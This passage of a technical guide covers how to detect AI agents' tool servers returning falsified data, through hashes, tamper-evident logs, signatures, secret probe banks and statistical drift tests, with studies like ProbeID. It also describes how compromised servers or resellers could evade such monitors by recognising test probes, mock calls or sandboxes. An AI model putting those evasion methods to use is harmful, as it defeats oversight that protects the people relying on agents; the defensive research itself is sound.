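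Hashes also catch small changes in large responses. Chen and colleagues requested several records at once from a server that altered one field. Their distance measure, which runs from 0 for identical responses to 1 for completely different ones, gave 0.083 for a single record but only 0.002 for 40. Their threshold in this test was 0.05, so the system treated the result as ambiguous for two or more records. A hash would have changed in every case. The same sensitivity makes hashes unsuitable when legitimate answers vary slightly. Those cases need the statistical tests described later.

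### Tools with repeatable answers

Hash comparison suits tools that should always give the same answer to the same input, such as unit conversions, deterministic calculations, and lookups of reference values like the atomic weight of copper. In a study of 77 mathematical, scientific, medical and unit-conversion tools, Chen and colleagues found that exact comparison at its standard thresholds never rejected the unmanipulated version of a tool.

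Even these tools can return harmlessly different output after a change of software. Chen and colleagues compared the standard JSON writers of Python and of V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. Python wrote one number as 62.0, while V8 wrote it as 62. Python also wrote "é" as an escape code, which V8 did not. The canonical form would remove these differences in ordinary JSON fields, but the tools returned their output as a text string, which ProbeID compares literally. A supplier that moved its server between Python and JavaScript could therefore trigger alarms without changing any data.

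Hashes can differ even for archived documents, which nobody should alter, because they depend on how the server delivers the documents. For *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web* (2023), Aturban, Klein and colleagues downloaded 16,627 archived pages from 17 web archives 39 times over 442 days. They hashed each page together with its images, style sheets and scripts, and 88.45% of the pages produced more than one hash. About one in six of those pages produced a different hash every time.

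Most of the reasons lay in how archives display pages. They add banners with current information, rewrite links, and fetch the copy of each image closest in time, which can change as the archive grows. Scripts in the page can also produce different content on each visit. Hashing therefore works for an archived file that the server delivers unaltered, such as the original PDF of a contract, but badly for a web page that the archive rebuilds for each visitor. Some archives offer a version of the page meant to be unmodified, but Aturban and colleagues found that it is sometimes altered too.

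Hash comparison works poorly for live prices, web searches and weather reports because their correct answers change. It also works poorly for text from a language model, even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next word, because other parts of the system that runs the model can still affect its output. Chen and colleagues found no changes when a model repeated 900 multiple-choice decisions, but they warn that this setting does not guarantee identical output. A generated summary can vary in many more ways than a single number.

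### Sixteen servers over eleven weeks

Chen and colleagues also measured how often the answers of real MCP servers change. They chose servers from public registries by the publisher's reputation and the number of downloads, and included only those that offered read-only access without a key. They pinned each server to an exact version. Of the 18 servers they installed, two did not start without keys, which left 16 servers with 59 tools.

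The researchers sent each question three times at the start to see how much the answers varied on their own. They then repeated the same questions eleven times, first after 24 hours and last after 77 days. A tool counted as having drifted only if its later answers differed from the originals more than the answers in the first three rounds differed from one another.

At the start, 35 tools returned the same answers all three times, although ten of these returned an error for every question. Chen and colleagues did not classify another eight tools, on two servers, that returned only errors. They classed the remaining 16 tools, on four servers, as noisy. These tools included searches of software documentation and scientific papers, whose results varied between calls.

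The figure of 16 probably overstates the noise, because it seems to count every tool on any server whose responses varied. The weather server's six tools had a mean distance of 0.18, and one had a distance of 1.00, so the other five must have varied very little. Still, only 25 of the 59 tools clearly gave repeatable answers that were not all errors.

Over the eleven weeks, seven tools drifted beyond their own noise:

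| Tools | What changed | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Three weather tools | Current conditions, forecast and air quality | The weather |
| An AWS documentation recommender | Its recommendations moved further from the originals until none matched by day 55 | Probably the online service it queries, though the researchers did not identify the exact cause |
| Two file tools and one tool on a reference server | The wording of error messages | A reinstallation brought in a different version of a validation library |

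The server versions stayed the same throughout. The last three tools changed because a library was not pinned, as on Corelight's workstation. The recommender changed because its data came from outside the package. Its distance rose from 0.10 after one day to 0.54 after 22 days and 1.00 after 55 days, while two other tools on the same server did not change.

Chen and colleagues found no evidence of malice in any of these changes. They also excluded three tools whose answers had changed because of the test setup. Two returned only errors from a closed connection. The third listed the directories it was allowed to read, and its answer changed after someone renamed a folder on the test machine. A customer's monitor would raise alarms for such changes too, and someone would have to trace the cause.

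A monitor that reported every difference would have flagged 12 of the 59 tools after 24 hours. Four had drifted beyond their noise, two differed because of faults in the test setup, and six had varied as usual. However, a rule that allows for noise can miss drift. When the researchers applied one such acceptance rule to the last round, it accepted four of the seven drifted tools. For three of those four, they had recorded only one question, too few for the rule to reject anything.

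The census is small and its servers came from reputable publishers, so the share of seven in 59 may not hold elsewhere. But it gives a rough idea of what an honest operator can change in under three months without a new version number. A mismatch is a reason to investigate, but on these figures the explanation will usually be harmless.

### What a matching hash proves

If the hashes match, the server has given the same answer to the same question as before, apart from anything the canonical form ignores. The chance that two different texts share a SHA-256 hash is negligible. A match does not show that the recorded answer was true, since a snapshot taken after the manipulation began would contain the false 58.50 euros. Monitors that learn from past responses have the same problem.

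A match also doesn't show that the answer is still true. Suppose the supplier cuts the price of VALVE-220 from 48.50 to 44.00 euros, but a compromised server keeps returning 48.50, so the hash still matches the recorded answer. If a competitor charges 46.00, the agent buys there and the company pays 400 euros too much for 200 valves. An attacker can do this by replaying old responses with a new `as_of` time, without inventing any data. For a price that normally changes every few months, a long run of matches is therefore weak reassurance and could be a warning sign.

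A match is also evidence only about the question the monitor sent. The server might return a correct answer for VALVE-220 and a false one for VALVE-230, so the choice of questions matters, as the next section explains. Comparing responses cannot reveal actions that leave the response unchanged, such as the blind copies that `postmark-mcp` sent.

### Logs that reveal later changes

Hashes can also protect the record of what a server returned. If the purchasing company discovers in January that it overpaid in November, it will want to know which price the agent received and whether anyone has edited the log since. A hash-chained log makes such edits detectable by including the previous entry's hash in each new one:

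```text
hash(n) = SHA-256( hash(n-1), n, canonical form of entry n )
```

*aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for an authorization service outside the agent's machine, builds its log in this way. If someone changes the price in entry 17, the stored hash of entry 17 no longer matches. If they recalculate that hash, entry 18 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. A checking program starts from a fixed initial value and recalculates the whole chain. The checking program in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the position of the first mismatch.

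Someone with full access to the log could rewrite every entry and produce a new, consistent chain. To detect this, the company has to regularly store the latest hash where that person can't alter it, such as with an outside party.

*Epistemic Guard* (2026) describes a signed receipt for every tool call that records the tool's name, the arguments, the time, whether the call succeeded and a SHA-256 hash of the output. The company could use the hash to confirm that a saved copy of the response is genuine, but it could not recover the price from the hash, so it also needs to keep the responses. *aiAuthZ* allows old contents to be erased without breaking the chain, since the chain covers only their hashes.

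Even an intact chain may be incomplete, as *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) shows with a short proof. If an agent makes two calls in one month and logs both, and in another month makes the same two calls plus a third that it doesn't log, the two logs are identical and both pass every check. Nobody who reads only the log can tell the months apart.

Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers made 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's own software kept. The hash chain exposed none of them, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28. The company should therefore record the calls in a separate proxy or gateway and make sure the agent cannot reach the supplier by any other route.

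Standards for such logs are still in development. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force for a log format with SHA-256 chains and optional signatures. The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others, but it does not require the logs to be tamper-evident.

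None of this helps the agent at the moment of purchase, because if the server returned a false price of 58.50 euros, the log also records 58.50. The log is useful afterwards, when the company investigates how long the false prices lasted and which orders they affected.

### Signed responses

A customer can use a signed response to check who produced the data and whether anyone changed it on the way. *Agentic AI Defense* (2026) describes an addition to MCP servers that attaches a signed field to each tool result. The server creates the signature when the tool returns, using a key that never leaves the server process. If an intruder in a gateway between supplier and customer changes a value from 48.50 to 58.50, the signature no longer matches the data.

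Like the message authentication that Maloyan and Namiot propose, the signature does not expose a false price that comes from the server itself or its database. A valid signature on 58.50 euros proves only that the holder of the key sent that figure.

The kind of signature affects what the customer can prove to others. *Agentic AI Defense* uses a secret key on a single machine, and either a shared secret or a public-key signature when the tools run on several machines. A signature made with a shared secret would be poor evidence in a dispute, because the customer could have created it. A public-key signature requires the supplier's private key, so the purchasing company could use it to show that the quotation of 58.50 came from the supplier's system, which its own log alone could not establish. In *Epistemic Guard*, the monitoring software signs the receipts, so they show what the monitor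 recorded but not who supplied the data.

A signature that covers a new timestamp will differ in every response, so a monitor that also compares responses by hash has to verify the signature first and then treat it as a volatile field.

### Hashes published by the data's author

Anyone who publishes a document can also publish its hash, so that people who get a copy elsewhere can check it. Suppose the valve's manufacturer publishes the hash of its data sheet on its own website, and the supplier's tool server delivers the file to the agent. The company hashes the delivered file and compares the result with the published hash. If the supplier's server has altered the maximum pressure, the hashes differ. The company doesn't need a snapshot from before the tampering began, so this check works even if the server was malicious from the first day.

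The file and its hash have to reach the customer through separate channels. Aturban and colleagues describe the common arrangement in which GitHub offers both together. A match then shows that the download is identical to GitHub's copy, but someone who could replace the file there could probably replace the hash as well.

This method requires the exact original file. If the tool server converts the data sheet to plain text or returns only the page on pressure limits, the hash won't match, even if every figure is correct. The host could fetch the original, check it and do the conversion itself. `get_price` has no original to check unless the supplier also publishes its price list as a file. The company could then compare the price of 58.50 euros with the list directly, provided the list is current and the intruder hasn't changed it too.

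## Testing a tool server with known questions

A monitor that always sends a tool the same question leaves most of the tool unchecked. It can check more of it by storing hundreds of questions with their answers and sending a random selection as test calls, or probes. ProbeID, the system that Chen and colleagues described in October 2026, works this way.

Probes, like hash comparison, suit technical data better than prices, unless a contract fixes the prices for a period. Suppose the valve supplier also offers a tool, `get_spec`, that returns a valve's SKU, maximum pressure in bar, thread size and material. If `get_spec` gives the maximum pressure of VALVE-220 as 25 bar instead of 16, as the altered data sheet did, the agent may order a valve that is too weak for its pipe.

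### How ProbeID checks a tool

ProbeID records answers once, when the customer admits the tool, and tests the server again at the time of use:

```text
at admission, while the server is believed honest:
    bank = up to 512 valid inputs, built from the inputSchema
    for each input:  store the canonical form of the answer
    send the inputs again, and store the average difference s

at each check:
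    draw m inputs from the bank at random, in secret
    send them to the server now in use
    d = average distance between the new and the stored answers
    if d <= s + tolerance:  accept
    else:                   abstain
```

The generator builds inputs from the limits of number ranges, the entries in lists of permitted values, combinations with and without optional fields, and random valid values. This suits a calculator, but random text in the `sku` field of `get_spec` would almost never match a real valve. For tools like this, Chen and colleagues drew inputs such as cities and file paths from prepared lists, including some invalid entries. The purchasing company could take SKUs from the supplier's catalogue.

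The value s measures how much an honest server's answers vary. It is zero for a tool that always gives the same answer. When ProbeID abstains, it does not approve the server, and the host has to refuse the call or ask a person.

### Why the test needs recorded answers

A tool's description cannot replace the recorded answers, because MCP does not force a tool's code to match its description. *Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines how servers behave when their descriptions are misleading. A description of `get_spec` also doesn't give each valve's maximum pressure, so it is consistent with both 16 and 25 bar.

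Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MCPShield*, tested a method that doesn't need recorded answers. Before the agent first uses a server, the system sends it invented inputs, and a language model judges whether the results fit the server's description. Against servers that turned harmful later, this first stage caught only 2 to 55% of attacks, depending on the model. Two later stages, which watched what the server did on the machine and compared its behaviour over time, raised the total to between 79 and 98%. The whole system also wrongly rejected honest servers, at average rates ranging from 2 to 29% across models.

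The low figures for the first stage support testing at the time of use. But the attacks in these tests aimed at harmful actions, such as stealing files, so the figures do not measure how well the system detects false data.

*From Component Manipulation to System Compromise* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Connor, a detector that runs a server's tools in a simulated host and looks for behaviour that departs from each tool's stated purpose. Connor scored 94.6% on F1, a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. The study covered theft, backdoors and unauthorised commands but expressly excluded tampered responses and misinformation, so a server could pass Connor's test and still return a false reading such as 25 bar.

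### Measuring the distance between answers

ProbeID's structural distance compares answers field by field on a scale from 0 to 1. Two single values have distance 0 if they are equal and 1 otherwise. For an object with several fields, the distance is the average over all fields that appear in either answer, and a field missing from one of them counts as 1. ProbeID compares lists the same way, position by position.

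If `get_spec` returns 25 bar instead of 16 and the other three fields are correct, the distance is 1/4, or 0.25. ProbeID also compares whether the call succeeded and any change it can observe in the server's stored state, and combines the three results:

```text
distance = 1 − (1 − output) × (1 − status) × (1 − state)
         = 1 − (1 − 0.25)   × (1 − 0)      × (1 − 0)      = 0.25
```

It then averages the distances over all m probes. A simpler alternative is exact equality, which assigns a distance of 1 to any two answers that differ. A server that falsifies the pressure of every valve has an average distance of 0.25 under the structural rule and 1 under exact equality.

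Let μ be the average distance that a server would have over all possible probes. The margin γ is the smallest difference between a wrong server's μ and the genuine server's:

```text
γ = smallest μ(wrong server) − μ(genuine server)
```

If the genuine `get_spec` always repeats its recorded answers, its μ is 0, and the server that falsifies every pressure has a margin of 0.25 under the structural rule. A server that falsifies only half of the pressures has a margin of 0.125, and a smaller margin requires more probes.

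### Choosing the right server among several

An agent may find several servers with the same description, because an impostor can copy the genuine one word for word. ProbeID sends the same probes to every candidate and chooses the one with the smallest average distance. Chen and colleagues show that the choice is correct with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of probes satisfies

```text
m > (2/γ²) × ln(2N/δ)
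```

where N is the number of candidates and ln is the natural logarithm. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of random samples. For one server, the probability that the measured average misses its true value μ by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2mε²). For N servers, the probability that at least one average is that far off is at most N times as large. If every average is within γ/2 of its true value, the genuine server must come out nearest. Setting ε to γ/2 and requiring 2N·exp(−mγ²/2) to be below δ gives the bound.

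With a margin of 0.2, nine candidates and a 5% risk of error, the calculation is

```text
2/γ²     = 2/0.04         = 50
ln(2N/δ) = ln(18/0.05)    = ln 360 = 5.886
m        > 50 × 5.886     = 294.3, so 295 probes
```

Each of the nine servers has to answer all 295 probes, so choosing among them takes 2,655 calls. With 90 candidates, the number of probes per server rises only to 410, because N appears inside the logarithm. Halving the margin to 0.1 raises the number for nine candidates much more, to 1,178.

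The bound assumes that the genuine server is among the candidates, that every other candidate differs from it by at least γ, and that the monitor draws probes at random. Probe results must also be independent, which rules out tools whose answers depend on earlier calls. The monitor can draw at random from the stored bank, but γ then applies only to the questions in the bank, and a server may differ from its record more or less often on the agent's real questions.

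ProbeID can also return no decision when the two nearest candidates are too close. This keeps the probability of a wrong choice below δ even if the margin is smaller than expected, but guaranteeing a decision then takes about four times as many probes, or 1,178 in the example. The 5% limit applies to all checks, including those that end without a decision, so if ProbeID seldom decides, more than 5% of its decisions could be wrong.

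### When one mismatch is an alarm

The purchasing company usually has an easier problem, because it has already approved one server and wants to know whether that server has started to return false answers. If the tool is deterministic, an uncompromised server always repeats its recorded answer, so a single mismatch justifies an alarm.

Let φ be the share of inputs for which the server now gives a false answer. One random probe misses the change with probability 1 − φ, and m independent probes all miss it with probability (1 − φ)^m. The monitor therefore finds the change with probability

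```text
1 − (1 − φ)^m
```

| Share of inputs falsified | Probes for a 95% chance of detection | Probes for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Chen and colleagues tested the formula with a running server that added two numbers and an impostor that gave wrong sums for about 30% of inputs. Using eight random probes, they told the two apart in 93% of 30 trials, compared with the 94% the formula predicts.

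The formula also shows that random testing is inefficient against a narrow attack. If the supplier's catalogue has 5,000 products and someone falsifies only the data for VALVE-220, the monitor would have to check 4,750 different products for a 95% chance of including it. The company needs far fewer probes if it tests only the products it buys. If it buys 40 products, 40 probes cover them all.

Honest answers sometimes vary, and a monitor that allows for this variation will also miss some false answers. With 512 probes and an error risk of 5%, ProbeID's standard rule accepts an average distance up to 0.060 above the honest server's own. A server that falsifies one input in twenty has an average distance of about 0.05 even when answers are compared by exact equality, so it can pass. In a study of 38 tools, Chen and colleagues found that such servers passed on 14 of the 22 tools that ran locally,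 even though the monitor sent every probe in the bank. Under the one-mismatch rule, 59 probes would usually have been enough to catch such a server on a tool whose answers never vary.

The researchers later added a stricter rule whose tolerance falls to zero when the monitor sends the whole bank. It rejected every malicious change that at least one probe reached, but it also rejected every legitimate update that changed an answer. The standard rule can be useless for tools whose answers vary widely. For one weather tool, the permitted distance exceeded the largest possible distance, so the rule accepted a server that falsified every answer.

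### Results against copied descriptions

To test the choice among several candidate tools, Chen and colleagues built a benchmark from stored responses of real APIs. They paired each genuine tool with up to eight impostors that had the same description. Half of the impostor types changed values in the responses, and the other half left out a field.

ProbeID identified the genuine tool among eight impostors in 95.6% of 450 cases, using at most 12 probes per case. Two methods that matched the text of descriptions and a language model that ranked them each succeeded in 11.1%, the rate for random choice among nine tools, because copied descriptions contain no information about which tool is genuine. Testing for exact equality worked as well as ProbeID's distance measure, so these results don't show that the measure is especially good. In a related test with four impostors, comparing only the type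 and length of each answer succeeded in 92.7% of cases, so most of those impostors were easy to recognise.

In all 20 cases that ProbeID missed, at least one impostor had the same canonical answers as the genuine tool on every available probe. The researchers counted these ties as failures.

A language model can also compare the answers. Qwen2.5-32B received the recorded and new answers, mostly shortened, and identified the genuine tool among nine in 95.0% of cases on a slightly different set. It took 3.4 seconds per decision on a graphics processor, while ProbeID's calculation took 3.5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor core. Neither time includes the probe calls, which often take longer than the comparison.

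The 95.6% comes from a forced choice with a fixed set of probes, so the mathematical guarantee does not apply to it. When the researchers applied thresholds based on the theory to the same 450 cases, ProbeID decided only 69, all correctly. The test used twelve probes, far fewer than the 295 in the earlier example.

### How many probes exposed real changes

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues tested whether ProbeID would reject a replaced server when no genuine one was available for comparison. They used four servers with 77 tools for mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculations and scientific computing. They replaced each server with a copy that falsified some answers, and in later tests ten of the tools gave an agent wrong values. Each tool had a bank of up to 512 probes, from which the researchers made 1,000 random draws for every sample size.

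The probes could reach the change in eight of the ten falsified tools. The table shows how often, on average, ProbeID wrongly accepted these eight tools.

| Probes per check | Exact equality | Structural distance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15.4% | 80.7% |
| 32 | 0.6% | 75.0% |
| 64 | 0% | 55.2% |
| 128 | 0% | 13.5% |
| 256 | 0% | 0.7% |
| 512 | 0% | 0% |

Exact equality needed fewer probes than structural distance because a false conversion changed only one of several fields in the answer. Structural distance scored such an answer as mostly correct, so its margin on the conversion tools was 0.13 to 0.18, compared with 0.65 to 0.88 for equality. Neither method rejected a genuine tool in any draw. Equality's advantage depends on deterministic answers. When the values from a genuine tool vary, equality does much worse, and maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical test, does better than either method.

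The other two falsified tools passed every check, however many probes were used. `determinant` calculates a property of a matrix that the user has stored by name. The generated probes used names that did not exist, so the genuine and false servers both replied that they could not find the matrix. `convert_batch` accepts a list of conversions, each with its own fields. The generator could produce only seven different inputs for it, and none used a type of conversion that the false server had changed.

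Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no protection when the probes do not reach the change. Drawing more probes from the same bank cannot help, but writing better ones could. A useful probe for `determinant` would first store a matrix and then request its determinant. For `convert_batch`, the customer could take inputs from the agent's past calls and record the answers while the customer still trusts the server.

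### An agent with and without the check

Chen and colleagues also gave the four servers to an agent that used the Qwen2.5-32B model and had it work on 16 tasks from MCP-Bench, a collection of tasks that require real MCP servers. In half of the conditions, the false servers replaced the genuine ones under the same names and definitions. The researchers then repeated every call on the genuine server to find out which values had been false. They called a task tainted if the agent had received at least one false value.

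| Servers | Check | False values among replayed calls | Tainted tasks | Calls refused | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | None | 0 of 1,388 | 0 of 16 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Genuine | ProbeID | 0 of 1,347 | 0 of 16 | 0 | 1.000 |
| False | None | 93 of 1,476 | 15 of 16 | 0 | 1.000 |
| False | ProbeID | 20 of 1,159 | 9 of 16 | 102 | 1.000 |

In this test, ProbeID used the structural distance and sent its whole question bank at each check. The share of false values fell from 6.3% to 1.7%, and all 20 remaining false values came from `determinant` and `convert_batch`. Six previously tainted tasks were no longer tainted, and no other task became tainted. Two repetitions gave the same numbers of tainted tasks. However, the sample is small, and the 95% interval for the reduction in tainted tasks runs from 12.5 to 62.5 percentage points.

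The benchmark's task success score was perfect in all four conditions because it measures whether the agent appears to have completed the task. The benchmark does not repeat the agent's calls on a genuine server to check the values. An agent that receives a well-formed but wrong temperature conversion can still finish the remaining steps and write a complete report. The benchmark's judge, which used the same language model as the agent, gave slightly higher average completion ratings with the false servers than with the genuine ones.

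A company that measures its purchasing agent by completed orders has the same problem. Every order based on a false maximum pressure would count as a success until someone fitted the valve. To find the error, the company has to check some values against an independent record, as the researchers did.

The study does not show how many final answers were wrong, because an agent may receive a false value and not use it. It also does not show that agents did better work with the check. ProbeID refused 102 calls without supplying the correct values, including all seven calls to the unit converter in one task.

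### Keeping the probes secret

If an attacker knows the probes, a compromised server can answer them correctly and falsify everything else. Chen and colleagues tested this with an impostor that gave the genuine answer on a chosen share ρ of inputs. If the impostor must choose those inputs before the monitor draws its probes, m random probes expose it with probability 1 − ρ^m. This is the earlier formula with ρ = 1 − φ.

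The probes came from a bank of 256, and each setting had 160 trials. When the impostor answered half of all inputs honestly, eight secret probes exposed it every time. When it answered about 90% honestly, sixteen probes exposed it in 84.4% of trials. When the probes were fixed and the impostor already knew them, they never exposed it, however many there were.

Drawing a secret sample protects the bank only temporarily, because a server can store every question it receives. In the agent study, the monitor revealed its whole bank at the first check. Chen and colleagues suggest a larger bank with some probes held back, but they say this only delays the exposure. Adding probes later is also hard, because the customer may no longer have a server it trusts to provide the answers.

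For a tool with a limited number of inputs, the company can avoid this problem by recording the answer to every possible input at the start. If the bank covers all 5,000 products, the supplier's server can't pick out tests by checking whether a question is in the bank, because every question the agent can ask is there. It would have to identify which individual calls are tests.

Auditors of language models have studied in more detail how a service could recognize test questions. Some companies resell access to other companies' models, and a dishonest reseller can charge for an expensive model while using a cheaper one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that a provider could detect specially built test questions and send only those to the model it advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) notes that a provider could also randomly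 mix answers from the two models to make the difference harder to measure.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses short factual questions that resemble ordinary requests and that the auditor can easily replace. The genuine model must answer each question consistently, but not necessarily correctly, because the test checks only whether new answers match the recorded ones. The method detected all 155 substitutions in a controlled test and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons without a substitution. In a field test, it flagged 7 of 28 resold models as inconsistent with the advertised ones. Fang and colleagues do not claim that the method is secure against a reseller that recognises every question.

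The supplier's server could recognise a monitor even without unusual wording in its questions, for example from five hundred requests sent in alphabetical order at three in the morning, or from a separate user account. The monitor should therefore send its probes through the same proxy and with the same credentials as the agent, at varying times and between real calls. Using the agent's account also matters because a server could falsify answers for one customer only. MCPShield instead marks its test calls as mock calls, which would let a hostile server identify them and answer correctly only during tests.

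### Servers that lie only some of the time

A compromised server can return correct answers most of the time in two ways, which require different tests. If it falsifies only answers about certain products, repeating a question about another product won't detect this, so the monitor needs to ask about different products. If it falsifies a random share of its responses, or an attacker controls one of several machines behind the same address, any question may receive a false answer on one call and a true one on the next, so repeating a question helps.

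Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, studied the random case with resold language models. Their system, IRIS, measures how clearly the advertised model differs from possible substitutes, then fixes the number of test calls before contacting the suspected reseller. That number is roughly inversely proportional to the share of substituted answers, as in the table above, where detecting 1% takes about five times as many probes as detecting 5%. On average, IRIS detected resellers that substituted 30% of answers in 85% of tests and wrongly flagged honest services in 1.7%. These averages cover only pairs of models that differed clearly enough for the test.

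For a tool server with fixed answers, the same calculation is simpler because every false answer will differ from the record. If one of ten machines behind the supplier's address returns false pressures and each call reaches a random machine, 29 calls give a 95% chance of reaching the compromised one. But if the supplier always directs the monitor to the same machine, the monitor might never reach the compromised one, however many calls it makes.

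### Tools with memory and side effects

Some tools give different answers to the same question because earlier calls have changed their stored data. Chen and colleagues tested a counter that added 1 to its total at every call, and an impostor that added 2. When the monitor used one continuous session, even the genuine counter's answers differed from its record every time, and ProbeID abstained in all 30 trials. When each test started with a fresh copy of the server, ProbeID identified the genuine counter in all 30.

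The fresh copies ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that the tester can reset. For any tool with memory, the researchers recommend using either a sandbox or a test mode that makes no lasting changes. If neither is available, they say ProbeID should abstain. Probes within one sandbox session still affect each other, so the mathematical bound does not cover them.

Each probe also runs the tool, so a test call to the supplier's ordering tool could buy 200 valves, and a test of an email tool could send a message to a customer. The monitor must therefore probe only tools that just read data, or run the probes in a sandbox. It cannot rely on the server's own annotation that a tool is read-only, because the annotation may be false. In their survey of real servers, Chen and colleagues called only tools on their own approved list.

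A sandbox makes some useful tests possible. The researchers tested a storage tool whose false version silently ignored attempts to overwrite an existing value. The monitor stored a value, tried to overwrite it and read it back, which exposed the false version in every trial. They also tested a tool that should have required a valid access token. The monitor detected the false version, which accepted any token, by sending invalid ones. A false version that rejected every invalid token except the attacker's secret one would have passed.

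These impostors did not try to detect the sandbox, but another hostile server might do so and behave honestly only there. With a remote server, the company usually cannot start a fresh copy and has to depend on the supplier for a test system, which may run different code from the real one. Known questions are therefore poorly suited to remote tools that place orders or change records, and the company can test only the tools that supply the data used to decide on those orders and changes.

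### What repeated testing costs

Chen and colleagues sent 512 probes to a local server in 0.66 seconds. A weather service limited to one call per second took about 4.2 minutes to answer 96 probes. In the agent study, the run with genuine servers and the full check used 135,111 probe calls for the agent's 1,417 calls, or about 95 probes per agent call. Recording the banks at the start took another 76,174 calls.

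Exact equality with at most 32 probes per check used 8,412 probe calls instead of 126,428. It left 22 false values and eight tainted tasks, about the same protection as the full check. The researchers chose this setting after seeing earlier results, so it may do less well on other servers.

They also propose testing in stages. The monitor sends eight probes, then sends more only if the result is unclear. It must divide the allowed error risk among the stages, because each one adds another chance of a false alarm. When answers were compared by exact equality, this version rejected the eight detectable false tools after 12.5 probes on average. Approving a genuine tool took longer, up to 128 probes for nearly all of the 77, because a few correct answers cannot rule out a small share of false ones.

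For the purchasing company, the time a check takes depends mainly on how quickly the supplier's server responds. At 1.7 seconds per call, 59 probes take about 100 seconds, which is too long to wait before every order but short enough to run several times a day. A server that starts returning false answers between two checks can still mislead the agent until the next one. Before an expensive order, the company can run a few extra probes, including some about products similar to the one it is about to buy.

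## Statistical tests for a shift in tool responses

When a tool's legitimate responses vary, as prices do, a monitor can compare groups of responses instead of individual ones. It can test whether recent responses could have come from the same distribution as those in the known-good snapshot. A distribution describes which values occur and how often.

A statistical test assumes that nothing has changed and calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. This probability is the p-value. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever the p-value is below 0.05 will raise a false alarm in about 5% of its tests on an unchanged server. The power of a test is the probability that it raises an alarm when a particular change has occurred.

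### What to measure

A monitor can test any quantity it can extract from a response.

| Measurement | Example | What a shift could mean | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric value | The price from `get_price` | Raised or lowered prices | Kolmogorov–Smirnov, CUSUM |
| Category frequency | How often `in_stock` is false | Hidden stock | Chi-square, population stability index |
| Missing field | How often an optional restock date is absent | Withheld data | Chi-square |
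| Record count | The number of valves a catalogue search returns | A shortened list | Kolmogorov–Smirnov |
| Length | The number of characters in the text | Added instructions or omitted terms | Kolmogorov–Smirnov |
| Delay | The time until the response arrives | A different machine or an intermediary | Kolmogorov–Smirnov |
| Text embedding | A product description converted to a list of numbers that reflects its meaning | A change of wording or subject | Maximum mean discrepancy |

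The two groups of responses must come from comparable requests. Suppose 80% of the purchasing agent's requests in October are for small valves at 20 euros and the rest are for large ones at 100 euros. The average quotation is 36 euros. In November the company builds a pumping station and half of the requests are for large valves, so the average rises to 60 euros even though no price has changed.

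The company can avoid this by always asking about the same products, or by dividing each price by a reference price, such as a competitor's quotation for the same product on the same day. For VALVE-220, the ratio is 48.50/52.00 = 0.933 when the supplier's server returns the true price and 58.50/52.00 = 1.125 when it returns the false one. The ratio stays roughly the same if both suppliers raise their prices together.

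### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on 600 prices

The company now collects price ratios for 500 products while it trusts the server, and later for another 100. It picks the products at random from the catalogue. Asking for VALVE-220 a hundred times in one afternoon would not work, because the server would return the same price each time and the test would count every copy as separate evidence.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two sets of numbers without assuming a particular shape for their distribution. For any value x, let F(x) be the share of baseline ratios that are no larger than x, and G(x) the same share of the recent ratios. If 80% of the baseline ratios and 70% of the recent ones are at or below 1.00, the gap at that point is 0.10. The test uses the largest gap at any point:

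```text
D = largest value of |F(x) − G(x)|

5% threshold = 1.358 × √((n + m) / (n × m))
             = 1.358 × √(600 / 50,000)        = 0.149
```

Here n is 500 and m is 100. If D is 0.10, the monitor raises no alarm. The threshold assumes that ties between values are rare. When many values are tied, as with prices rounded to whole euros, the false alarm rate falls below 5%, but the test also misses more real changes.

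### Why one false price in twenty goes unnoticed

Suppose the compromised server falsifies the price in one response out of twenty, and let A(x) be the share of false ratios no larger than x. The recent responses then come from a mixture of honest and false ones:

```text
G(x)          = 0.95 × F(x) + 0.05 × A(x)
|G(x) − F(x)| = 0.05 × |A(x) − F(x)|  ≤  0.05
```

However extreme the false prices are, they move the underlying distribution by at most 0.05, about a third of the threshold, so an alarm would depend mostly on chance differences between the samples. Enlarging only the recent sample doesn't solve the problem. With 500 baseline prices, the threshold never falls below 0.061, so the baseline has to grow as well. The table shows how large two equal samples must be before the threshold falls to the largest shift the attacker could cause.

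| Share of responses with false prices | Prices needed in each sample |
|---|---|
| 20% | 93 |
| 10% | 369 |
| 5% | 1,476 |
| 1% | 36,889 |

Even at these sizes, the test would miss many such changes, because the observed gap varies around its true value. The sizes also apply only if the false ratios lie above all the honest ones. If the two overlap, the shift is smaller and the samples must be larger. For a tool with fixed answers, 59 probes gave a 95% chance of detecting false answers that occur one time in twenty. Detection therefore takes many times more probes when honest answers vary.

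A single false response among 100 moves the recent distribution by at most 0.01. But the agent needs only one quotation to place its order, so the false price of 58.50 euros can cost the company 700 euros without visibly affecting the test. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is suited to sustained changes, such as a server that raises a large share of its prices for weeks. Checks on individual values, such as the range checks in SHIELD, are more likely to catch a single extreme price.

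### Shifts in categories

For categorical data, the chi-square test compares the observed counts with those expected if both samples had the same proportions. Suppose 50 of 500 products in the baseline sample were out of stock, and 20 of 100 in the recent sample are. Together that is 70 out of 600, so if the server hasn't changed, the expected counts are about 58.3 out of stock in the baseline sample and 11.7 in the recent one.

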